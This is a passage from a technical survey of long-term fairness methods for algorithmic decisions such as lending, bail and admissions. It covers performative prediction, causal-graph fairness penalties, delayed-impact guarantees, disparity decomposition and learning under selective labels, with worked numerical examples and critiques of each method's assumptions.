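The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups. This drives their repayment rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. If the bank retrained it, the new model would make less extreme predictions, so the optimal model isn't stable.

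Neither model is fair as measured by qualification parity. The gap in repayment between the groups is 40 percentage points if the bank makes the same prediction for everyone, 50 with the stable model and 53 with the optimal one. The loss counts only prediction errors, so it does not penalize this gap.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal model can't be further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the example, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.08. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions for searching for the optimal model directly. If the data produced by a blend of two models never give a higher loss than a blend of the data each produces separately, a positive γ − 2εβ is enough, which in the example would require ε to be below 0.5. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when such conditions don't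 hold, it is hard to confirm that a model is optimal, because that means comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce.

### Fairness along chosen paths

One remedy is to include fairness in the model's training objective. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) does this with an unrolled diagram called a time-lagged causal graph. Its simplest form is the Fair-MDP without the arrows from group to the features in later rounds. Deploying a model is a policy intervention on the decisions in every round.

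Hu and Zhang define two measures of unfairness:

- The long-term measure is the change in the probability of acceptance in the final round if a person's group changed, counting only influence that passes through their features and earlier decisions.
- The short-term measure is the change in a single round through the direct arrow from group to decision.

For example, the bank's old policy ignored group membership but accepted 66% of group 1 and 34% of group 2 because their scores differed. Its short-term measure is zero. If the scores stayed the same until the final round, its long-term measure would be 0.32.

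Some features may be legitimate grounds for a decision and change only for reasons outside the system. Hu and Zhang leave out paths through these features, so their long-term measure depends on a judgement about which paths are unfair as well as on the diagram's arrows. A bank that refused everyone would have zero unfairness on both the long-term and short-term measures, so Hu and Zhang minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the two kinds of unfairness.

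The data for the fairness terms depend on the model, which makes this a problem of performative prediction. The program trains a model, simulates how people's features would change under it, retrains on the simulated people, and repeats until the parameters stop changing. A bank that retrains on real data observes how people's features actually change, even if its diagram is wrong. The program instead computes those changes from the diagram and its equations, so if an arrow is missing, it may converge to the wrong model just as smoothly.

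For convergence, Hu and Zhang replace ε with a bound on it:

2mc(t* − 1) < γ/β

Here m is the largest distance between two possible values of the features, c limits how strongly a change in the model can affect the next round's features, and t* is the number of rounds. The condition gets stricter with more rounds, so c has to be four times smaller for five rounds than for two. The paper prints the right-hand side as β/γ, which reverses the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. Since β is never smaller than γ, the printed condition can be too loose. If β is four times γ, it allows a sensitivity of up to 4, but their theorem guarantees convergence only below 0.25. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that the condition may be hard to meet in practice, though their program converged when feedback was weak enough.

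They tested it on simulated loans to 5,000 people over five rounds. The other methods in the table treat all the data as a single round.

| Method | Accuracy, round 5 | Short-term unfairness, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 1 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.917 | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.814 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.352 |
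| Hu and Zhang | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

Their method almost eliminated long-term unfairness but had the lowest accuracy. On data that started from real Taiwanese credit card records, it reduced unfairness to 0.003 after four rounds, compared with 0.295 or more for the alternatives.

Hu and Zhang gave the program the true rule for how features change, to exclude errors from building the diagram, so their experiments don't test robustness to such errors. Each round, the true rule also adds to each person's features an amount that depends on their group. This is equivalent to an arrow from group to the features in every later round, which their simplest diagram doesn't have. A program that took its equations from that diagram would omit this effect.

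Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the final model is fair enough. Hu and Zhang replaced strict limits on unfairness with penalties, which are easier to handle but allow some violations, and they warn that the result may be less fair than the user requires. Even if the diagram is right, some effects along chosen paths can't be identified, and Hu and Zhang leave bounds on these to future work. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) cites work by Kun Jin and colleagues showing that standard fairness penalties may fail in performative prediction.

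### The option to return no model

A bank may have no equation for how its decisions affect people years later. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, use records of what happened to people instead, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. Their method, ELF, works as follows:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate model.
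3. In the other part, multiply each person's recorded outcome by the new model's probability of making the prediction that they received, divided by the old model's probability.
4. From these weighted outcomes, calculate a confidence bound on the group's average outcome under the new model.
5. Return the model if the bound meets the required standard. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For example, suppose a group's average savings rate must be at least 10%, and the weighted outcomes average 11% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 400 people from the group in the second part, the 90% lower bound is 10.4%, so the method returns the model. With 100 people, the bound is 9.7%, so it returns nothing, even though the estimate is still 11%.

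Weber and colleagues prove that the method returns an unfair model with probability at most δ, which the user chooses. They also prove that with enough data, it will almost certainly return a fair model if one exists that isn't on the borderline between fair and unfair. The limit δ applies to all runs, including those that return no model, so if the method returned a model in only 20% of runs, half of those models could be unfair without exceeding a limit of 10%.

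The user needs to know the probability with which the old model made each recorded prediction. There must also be overlap between the old model's predictions and the new one's. Weber and colleagues draw no causal diagram, but two of their assumptions amount to missing arrows:

- Both models' predictions depend only on the recorded features.
- Among people with the same features, group and label, a given prediction has the same later effect whichever model made it.

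The second assumption would fail if loan officers trusted the new model more than the old one and followed its predictions more often. The world must also stay the same from when the old records were collected to when the new model is deployed. Weber and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption when the outcome takes years to measure. One version of their confidence bound holds exactly only if the average of the weighted outcomes is normally distributed.

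They tested the method on data about young people in American foster care, using five features to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care. The requirement was that the average later outcome be at least as good as under the old model for both white and Black youth, with δ set to 10% for each group. Across 500 trials at each sample size, the method never returned an unfair model. All the alternatives, including logistic regression and methods that enforce demographic parity or equal opportunity, always failed the requirement for at least one group.

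The guarantee required more data and reduced accuracy. The method returned no model with fewer than 1,000 people, and returned one in 91% of trials with 4,096. With 1,000 people, its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the alternatives. The difference shrank with more data.

Weber and colleagues used features from real people but invented the later outcome, calculating it as 0.9 times the prediction plus 0.1 times random noise whose average depended on race. With this formula, a group's average outcome rises only if the model makes more positive predictions for that group, so the test checks only whether the new model makes positive predictions at least as often as the old one in each group. The formula also excludes the possibility that a positive prediction harms someone, as a loan does when the borrower defaults.

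### Splitting a gap in qualifications

A guarantee on a group's average outcome doesn't explain why two groups' outcomes differ. Lear and Zhang study the difference between groups in qualification gain, the total rise in people's qualifications, such as their credit scores, over the whole process. They model the process as a Markov decision process in which group membership may affect every part. To break this difference into parts, they compare the bank's policy with two imaginary ones. Under one, the bank never lends. Under the other, people's scores develop as they do under the real policy, but each year's gain is calculated as if the bank had refused them a loan that year.

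For example, suppose everyone in group 1 starts with a score of 630 and everyone in group 2 with 610. The bank lends to people above 620, and a loan adds 20 points. Group 1's scores also rise by 5 points a year with or without loans. Anyone who starts a year at 640 or above gains another 5 points. Group 2 gains nothing under any of the three policies, and group 1 gains:

| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
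|---|---|---|---|
| Real policy | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Never lend | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The disparity of 55 points has three parts:

- The direct policy effect is 55 − 15 = 40 points, which the loans add in the years when people get them.
- The indirect policy effect is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The first loan lifted group 1 above 640, where scores rise faster on their own.
- The spurious policy effect is the 10 points that would arise without any lending.

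"Spurious" is a slightly misleading name, because the 10-point gap is real. The bank just doesn't cause it.

Lear and Zhang connect the direct effect to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If the benefits have the same distribution in both groups over the whole process, benefit fairness makes the direct effect zero. Otherwise, they say, benefit fairness and a zero direct effect are incompatible. Suppose a loan would add 20 points for 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, and 5 points for everyone else. If the bank lends in both groups to 80% of those who would gain more and 20% of the others, the average direct gain is 11.5 points in group 1 and 5.5 in group 2. The bank could satisfy both goals here by lending to nobody, or by lending four times as often to the people who would benefit less,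 but neither policy is attractive.

They also trained policies in a lending simulator, with a penalty for the disparity in qualification gain. This reduced the disparity more than three other methods did. The direct effect changed more during training than the indirect one, which suggests that delayed effects are harder to correct.

The three parts always add up to the total, but training isn't guaranteed to shrink any of them. Calculating the parts also requires the correct transition probabilities. If a hidden factor affected both loans and scores in the records, the analyst's three parts would still add up, but to the wrong total.

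### Learning how people respond

A real lender usually doesn't know these transition probabilities. *Long-term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem. According to Lear and Zhang, the paper proves probabilistic bounds on the total loss and total fairness violation over the whole process. It also shows that long-term fairness may require a decision-maker to give up short-term gains.

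A bound on the total disparity still allows serious unfairness early on. For example, if the disparity is 0.3 for the first 100 rounds and zero for the next 9,900, the average is only 0.003, even though everyone who applied in the first 100 rounds faced an unfair lender. Valdrighi and colleagues place this work among methods that learn by exploration, and warn that exploration can be unethical in some settings. For example, it could mean tossing a coin to decide who gets bail.

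*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) aims for a stricter guarantee that, with high probability, the difference between the groups in individuals' average reward stays within a tolerance at all times, even during learning. The method first explores with a policy based on cautious assumptions about how people respond, then commits to a better one. In return, the guarantee on the final policy's performance is weaker, because it holds only relative to policies that keep the difference within a quarter of the tolerance.

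### When too little weight on fairness is a mistake

Giving up short-term gains may eventually benefit the lender too. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, from November 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues consider a list of policies that are each the best compromise between the lender's loss and fairness on today's data. They prove that, under certain conditions, for every policy with too small a fairness weight, some fairer policy on the list does at least as well on both measures and better on one once scores have responded to the lender's decisions.

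The conditions depend on the kind of fairness. Under Rawlsian fairness, where the goal is to improve the position of the worse-off group, the lender never lowers any group's acceptance rate. The main condition is that lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves them in a better state for the lender than refusing them would.

For example, with the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 4, the bank breaks even on average when it lends to someone who repays with probability 0.8. If this person repays, their score rises to one that corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.9, and a second loan next year earns 0.5 on average. If they default, the bank refuses them next year and earns nothing. The first loan therefore breaks even on average and adds an expected profit of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 next year. If the bank instead refused this person and their score stayed the same, its expected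 profit from them would be zero in both years.

The aim of egalitarian fairness is to equalise the groups, and the lender may do this partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group. In that case, the theorem also requires that the lender gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged group, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues ran simulations with American credit scores, in which a repayment added 75 points, a default subtracted 150 and a refusal subtracted 50. With Rawlsian fairness, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a mistake. At that weight, the lender's threshold fell from about 655 to 580 for Black applicants and didn't change for white applicants. Egalitarian fairness raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants made up 88% of the population,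 the higher threshold cost the lender more than it gained from additional loans to Black applicants, and its loss under egalitarian fairness was lowest with no weight on fairness.

The theorem compares policies only in the round after scores change, and leaves out what the extra loans lose in the first round. That loss is tiny for loans just below the break-even point but could be substantial for loans further below it. The simulations also measure unfairness by refusals, so a fairer result doesn't show that the extra loans raised anyone's score.

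### What each result assumes about the diagram

The few results that offer some robustness cover only a set of alternatives that the analyst chooses. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), for example, retrains against the worst distribution in a set around the observed data, and proves that this process converges. This could protect against a missing arrow only if the set included the distribution under the true diagram. In the loan officer example, 86% of borrowers repaid, but only 70% of all applicants would. The set would have to allow for this difference of 16 percentage points, and the bank could not learn from its records that the set needed to be that large.

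| Result | What it guarantees | What it assumes about the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues | Identification, from the back-door criterion | The arrows are right and the records include the variables needed to block confounding |
| Perdomo and colleagues | Retraining converges to a stable model | No diagram is needed, but the same model must always produce the same data, and the data must respond weakly |
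| Gao and colleagues | Confidence intervals for retrained and stable models, if samples are large | As for Perdomo and colleagues, plus a good estimate of how the data respond |
| *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* | Retraining against the worst case converges | No diagram is needed, but the true distribution must lie in the chosen set for the protection to apply |
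| Hu and Zhang | Retraining on simulated people converges | The arrows and equations are right, there are no hidden common causes, and someone has chosen the right unfair paths |
| Weber and colleagues | A low probability of returning a model that fails a group | Predictions depend only on recorded features, their effects are the same under any model, and the world doesn't change |
| Lear and Zhang | An exact split of the disparity in qualification gain | The process is Markov once group is known, and the transition probabilities are right |
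| Yin and colleagues | Probabilistic bounds on total loss and total unfairness | The dynamics can be unknown, but the decision-maker must be able to explore |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Some fairer policy is at least as good for both sides in the next round | Scores change by fixed amounts after a repayment, default or refusal, and repayment depends on score and group as before |

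## Can long-term fairness be guaranteed when rejected people's outcomes are unseen?

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi et al., May 2026) points out that most methods for long-term fairness assume the decision-maker learns everyone's outcome. But a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Adding a node for the recorded outcome, with arrows into it from the decision T and repayment Y, shows these selective labels on the bank's diagram. The recorded outcome equals Y if T = 1 and is blank if T = 0.

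If adjusting for the score and group removes all confounding, the bank can learn the repayment rate of every kind of applicant it sometimes accepts, but not of the kinds it never accepts.

### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example was bail, and their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

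Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict one releases 70. To test an algorithm, we take the 90 people the lenient judge released and count as detained the 20 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. If 10 of the remaining 70 failed to return to court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm did better at the same release rate. The comparison works even if the judges acted on things they never recorded, but it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released more people than the lenient judge did.

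D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the same problem while advising a microlending company. When the algorithm refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right. There was no such record for loans that the algorithm approved but an officer had refused.

Without further assumptions, the best one can do for those applicants is to calculate a range. D’Amour explains how a 2025 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues narrows it by combining two groups of decision-makers. Suppose an algorithm would approve 70% of applicants, and a lender assigns applicants at random to careful or lenient loan officers. Among the applicants the algorithm would approve, the results are as follows, as shares of all applicants:

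| Officers | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused by the officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 35% | 2% | 33% |
| Lenient | 33% | 10% | 27% |

The lenient officers' records alone show that between 10% and 37% of all applicants would get a loan from the algorithm and default. The careful officers' records show that at least 35% would repay, so the upper limit falls from 37% to 35%. The range is still wide because neither group of officers lent to everyone the algorithm would approve.

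### Why lenders must accept some uncertain applicants

A lender can also collect the missing outcomes itself. Suppose 1,000 people of a certain kind apply each year and each would repay with probability 0.9, but the bank's model predicts 0.6. With the usual gain of 1 from a repaid loan and loss of 4 from a default, the bank breaks even at 0.8, so it refuses them all. It never sees any of them repay, so retraining doesn't correct the model. If the model were too optimistic instead, the bank would see the defaults and retraining would correct it.

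If the bank accepted 5% of these applicants, about 45 of the 50 borrowers would repay, whereas the model predicted 30. If the model had been right, the bank would have lost about 50 on this experiment. It forgoes 500 a year in profit by refusing everyone.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. If the first policy is too strict and no update accepts anyone the previous policy would have refused, retraining never reaches the best policy. Some common learning algorithms behave this way because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, and a model trained on past borrowers may make none.

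More data of the same kind doesn't help. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a bank that lends above a fixed credit score, trains a model on the repayments, and uses the model to set a new policy. With 10,000 sampled scores and a starting threshold of 650 or higher, the new policy achieved demographic parity but was essentially useless for making a profit. Lower starting thresholds could lead to nearly the best possible profit, with less disparity than the most profitable policy. But with any strict threshold, the bank still never sees some people's outcomes.

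Their remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. This is the overlap condition again, so the bank can use inverse-propensity weights to estimate the profit and fairness of other policies. Only some decisions need to be random. In one version, the bank accepts all the applicants it expects to be profitable, and accepts the others with a probability that starts at one half just below the threshold and falls towards zero.

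Kilbertus and colleagues compared exploring policies with a strict threshold policy on data about American defendants. The threshold policy did slightly better at first. After 100 rounds, the exploring policies had higher total utility, even after counting losses from exploration, and less disparity in release rates. The data probably have selective labels too, but the simulation treats them as complete.

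The need to explore decreases as outcomes accumulate. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that if a decision-maker ignores individual features, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as the decision-maker observes more outcomes. Early on, this policy accepts people who look slightly unprofitable, because their outcomes improve later decisions.

Exploration is easier to defend for small loans than for bail, and Kilbertus and colleagues say criminal justice needs a wider discussion of random decisions. They also assume the population never changes, so their results don't cover feedback in which decisions change people's scores.

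### Fairness among accepted people

Valdrighi and colleagues add that feedback. Their diagram resembles the Fair-MDP, and each round includes a repayment node that the bank sees only after granting a loan. Creager and colleagues had estimated a new policy's effects with selective labels, but only for a single step and without a theorem about disparity.

The simplest way to handle missing outcomes is to ignore them and measure fairness among the people the bank accepted. Recall the two groups in which 70% and 30% of people have high scores. High scorers repay with probability 0.9 and low scorers with probability 0.5. If the bank lends only to high scorers, the measures are:

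| Measure | Borrowers, groups 1 and 2 | All applicants, groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification parity | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.62 |
| Accuracy parity | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.62 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.44 |

Every disparity is zero among borrowers, but among all applicants the disparity is 16 percentage points for both qualification parity and accuracy parity, and 37 for equal opportunity. The first two disparities among borrowers depend on whom the bank accepts. The equal opportunity disparity among borrowers is always zero, because the measure is the share of creditworthy people who got a loan, and every borrower got one.

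A program that tries to reduce the disparity among borrowers can therefore succeed without helping anyone. If equal opportunity is the fairness measure, the measured disparity among borrowers is zero, so the program only maximises profit.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The bank can instead train a model to predict the missing outcomes. If Ŷ is the prediction, the completed outcome is

Ỹ = TY + (1 − T)Ŷ = Y + (1 − T)(Ŷ − Y)

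The last term is zero for borrowers, whose outcomes are on record. Let rᵢ be the share of group i that the bank rejects, and εᵢ the average of Ŷ − Y among those people. The average of the completed outcomes in group i is then the true average plus rᵢεᵢ. Subtracting one group from the other gives, for qualification parity,

observed disparity = true disparity + (r₁ε₁ − r₂ε₂)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 700 in group 1 and 600 in group 2 would repay, so the true disparity in repayment rates is 0.10. The bank rejects 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, and its model overestimates the repayment rate of rejected people by 0.05 in group 1 and 0.15 in group 2.

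| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Rejected people | 200 | 600 |
| Extra repayers that the model predicts | 10 | 90 |
| Completed total | 710 | 690 |

The observed disparity is only 0.02. If the bank rejected 73% of group 2 and the errors stayed the same, the observed disparity would fall to zero. A program that minimises this disparity could therefore learn to reject more of the disadvantaged group.

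The same model errors can make the bank's decisions look less fair on another measure, equal opportunity. Suppose the bank accepts 630 of the 700 people in group 1 who would repay and 360 of the 600 in group 2. The true acceptance rates are 90% and 60%, a disparity of 30 points. With the completed outcomes, the rates become 630/710 (about 89%) and 360/690 (about 52%), and the disparity looks like about 37 points.

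### Bounding the error

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that two conditions together keep the true disparity in qualification parity within a tolerance ω:

- The observed disparity is at most ω/2.
- The difference between r₁ε₁ and r₂ε₂ is at most ω/2.

With a tolerance of 0.05, each limit is 0.025. The example meets the first condition because the observed disparity is 0.02, but fails the second because the difference is 0.08. The same conditions work for accuracy parity, while equal opportunity has stricter ones.

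The bank can't check the second condition directly, because it doesn't know how wrong its model is about rejected people. It can estimate the error from people it accepted under any earlier policy, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now rejects. Suppose low scorers make up 80% of rejected people and 20% of those accepted earlier. Each accepted low scorer gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each accepted high scorer gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the model overestimates repayment by 0.15 among low scorers and is right about high scorers, the estimated error is 0.2 × 4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Without the weights it would be 0.03.

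The estimate needs a safety margin, which Valdrighi and colleagues adapt from an earlier theorem on weighted data. The margin shrinks as the bank accepts more people, and it grows with the square root of the average squared weight. That average is 3.25 in the example, so the margin is 1.8 times as large as it would be if rejected and accepted people had the same mix of scores. Adding the margin to the estimate gives an upper bound on each group's error. The second condition then becomes

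r₁ × (bound for group 1) + r₂ × (bound for group 2) ≤ ω/2

A bank can meet this condition by improving its model, by making its accepted and rejected applicants more alike, or by rejecting fewer people from a group it can't predict well.

In practice, the margin is very large. For a linear model with ten possible scores, 95% confidence and 100,000 accepted people in each group, the formula in the paper's appendix gives a margin of about 0.19, even if the model makes no errors on past borrowers and the two mixes of scores are identical. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bank could reject only about 6% of each group. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

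The proof also has two gaps. First, it limits how far the model can overestimate repayment, then treats this as a limit on errors in both directions. A model that underestimates repayment by 0.15 has an error of −0.15, which is below any positive upper bound. Applying the theorem in both directions should fix this. Second, the weights assume each group's mix of features was the same under every earlier policy, although the method is meant for cases where decisions change people's features. The bank records everyone's features, so it could try to estimate how the mix has changed.

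### How SELLF works

The algorithm, SELLF, uses these conditions as a guide. It repeats the following steps:

1. Use the current policy to make decisions, and record the outcomes of accepted people.
2. Fill in the other outcomes with the prediction model.
3. Retrain that model on people accepted so far, giving more weight to those who resemble people the policy now rejects.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more reward, with one penalty if the observed disparity exceeds ω/2 and another if the weights are large.

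The second penalty encourages exploration, because accepting more of the people earlier policies rarely accepted reduces the weights. Without this penalty, the largest weight for the disadvantaged group rose above 150 in one lending test, so a single borrower could count as much as 150 typical ones. A moderate penalty gave the lowest true disparity of the five settings tested. The largest penalty gave the highest disparity, because the policy accepted too many people who would default.

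SELLF never calculates the full bound or checks that a policy meets it. Weber and colleagues' method can end without returning a model, but SELLF always returns a policy, even if the policy's disparity is well above the tolerance.

### Three simulated environments

Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations that start from real data but use invented rules for how people change. The target disparity was 0.05 in each.

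- Lending: applicants have one of ten credit scores, based on American data. A repayment raises the score by one step, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender gains 0.2 on a repayment and loses 0.8 on a default, the same ratio as in the earlier examples. The fairness measure is equal opportunity.
- Bail: the data cover defendants' ages and prior offences. Releasing someone who doesn't reoffend earns 0.1, and releasing someone who does costs 0.9. Defendants change only if they reoffend after release, which raises their count of prior offences. The measure is accuracy parity.
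- School admission: a preparatory programme selects students, using data on 10,000 people who took Brazil's national exam. Getting into the programme or passing the exam raises a student's later chance of passing, while age lowers it. The measure is qualification parity.

The table shows the average true disparity and the final reward. Every method started with a balance of 1,000. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that here maximises only reward, and POCAR adds a fairness penalty.

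| Method | Lending: disparity | Lending: reward | Bail: disparity | Bail: reward | School: disparity | School: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| POCAR, using only accepted people's outcomes | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| POCAR, using everyone's outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |
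| SELLF with some outright rejections | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 956 | 0.14 | 1,158 |

In lending, POCAR behaved almost exactly like PPO when it had only accepted people's outcomes, because its measured disparity was always zero. SELLF reduced the true disparity to 0.03, but the lender's profit fell by about 60%, from 625 to 246. The loss looks smaller in the final balances because they include the initial 1,000.

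SELLF also had lower disparity and higher reward than the version of POCAR that saw every outcome. Hidden outcomes can't be an advantage, so that version of POCAR probably wasn't close to the best possible policy. SELLF's incentive to accept more people may explain part of the difference. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each final policy only once and then ran it ten times, so they can't tell how much retraining would change the results.

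In the bail simulation, none of the methods in the table did better than detaining every defendant, which would leave the balance at exactly 1,000. When the researchers switched the measure to equal opportunity, a rival method called FOCOPS reached zero disparity by granting bail to nobody, which Valdrighi and colleagues note might not be ethical. Equal opportunity doesn't penalise a policy for releasing nobody from either group.

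No method reached the target in school admission, where the measure is the gap in students' chances of passing. That gap depends heavily on where students start. In lending, qualification parity was even harder to improve. Every method ended with a disparity of 0.42, including the one with access to all outcomes. Almost half of the Black applicants start in the two lowest score classes, where a loan is more likely to end in default than repayment. Lending to more of them would lower their scores on average.

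SELLF reached the target disparity of 0.05 in five of the nine combinations of environment and measure. It missed the target for qualification parity in all three environments and for accuracy parity in lending, where its disparity was 0.07. PPO, which was not trained for fairness, had a disparity of 0.04 there. Accuracy parity depends on correct decisions, as profit does, and SELLF's additional loans led to more defaults.

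### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem requires overlap between the people a policy rejects and those whom earlier policies might have accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) discusses why standard corrections for selection bias often fail with selective labels, even if the records include everything the experts knew. If experts consistently refuse a certain kind of person, the data contain no observed outcomes for such people that could be reweighted.

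Valdrighi and colleagues tested a mild violation with the version of SELLF in the last row of the table, which rejects anyone whose probability of acceptance is below 0.25. This version did about as well as the standard one, but earlier policies may have accepted some of these people before their probability fell below the cut-off. A harder test would start with a bank that had never lent to a whole category of applicants.

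Creating overlap can also harm borrowers. In the lending simulation, the bank lends to some high-risk applicants mainly to learn about them, and those who default lose a step in credit score, a loss that equal opportunity doesn't measure.

The second assumption is that the relationship between features and repayment doesn't change. SELLF pools outcomes from all its earlier policies, and its information about rejected people may come mostly from early policies that accepted more of them. If a recession then makes low scorers less likely to repay, these old records will overstate their chance of repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically, but the bank would need to lend to low scorers again to find out what had changed.

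The theorem also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. In the example of the loan officer who acts on unrecorded impressions, 86% of borrowers repay, but only 54% of rejected applicants would have repaid. A model trained on the borrowers therefore overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 32 percentage points. Weighting doesn't correct this because all the applicants have the same score.

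SELLF avoids this problem by making the decisions itself. Its policy uses only recorded features and chance, so nothing hidden can influence whom it accepts. The problem could return if loan officers could overrule it.

SELLF's drawback is that it has to deploy policies to learn. Training used 500,000 decisions, which would take 50 years at a bank with 10,000 applicants a year. The simulated applicants' scores also changed immediately after each decision. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by deployment may be infeasible when decisions have serious consequences, and they leave learning from historical records to future work. A version trained on such records would have to handle any hidden confounding and lack of overlap in them.
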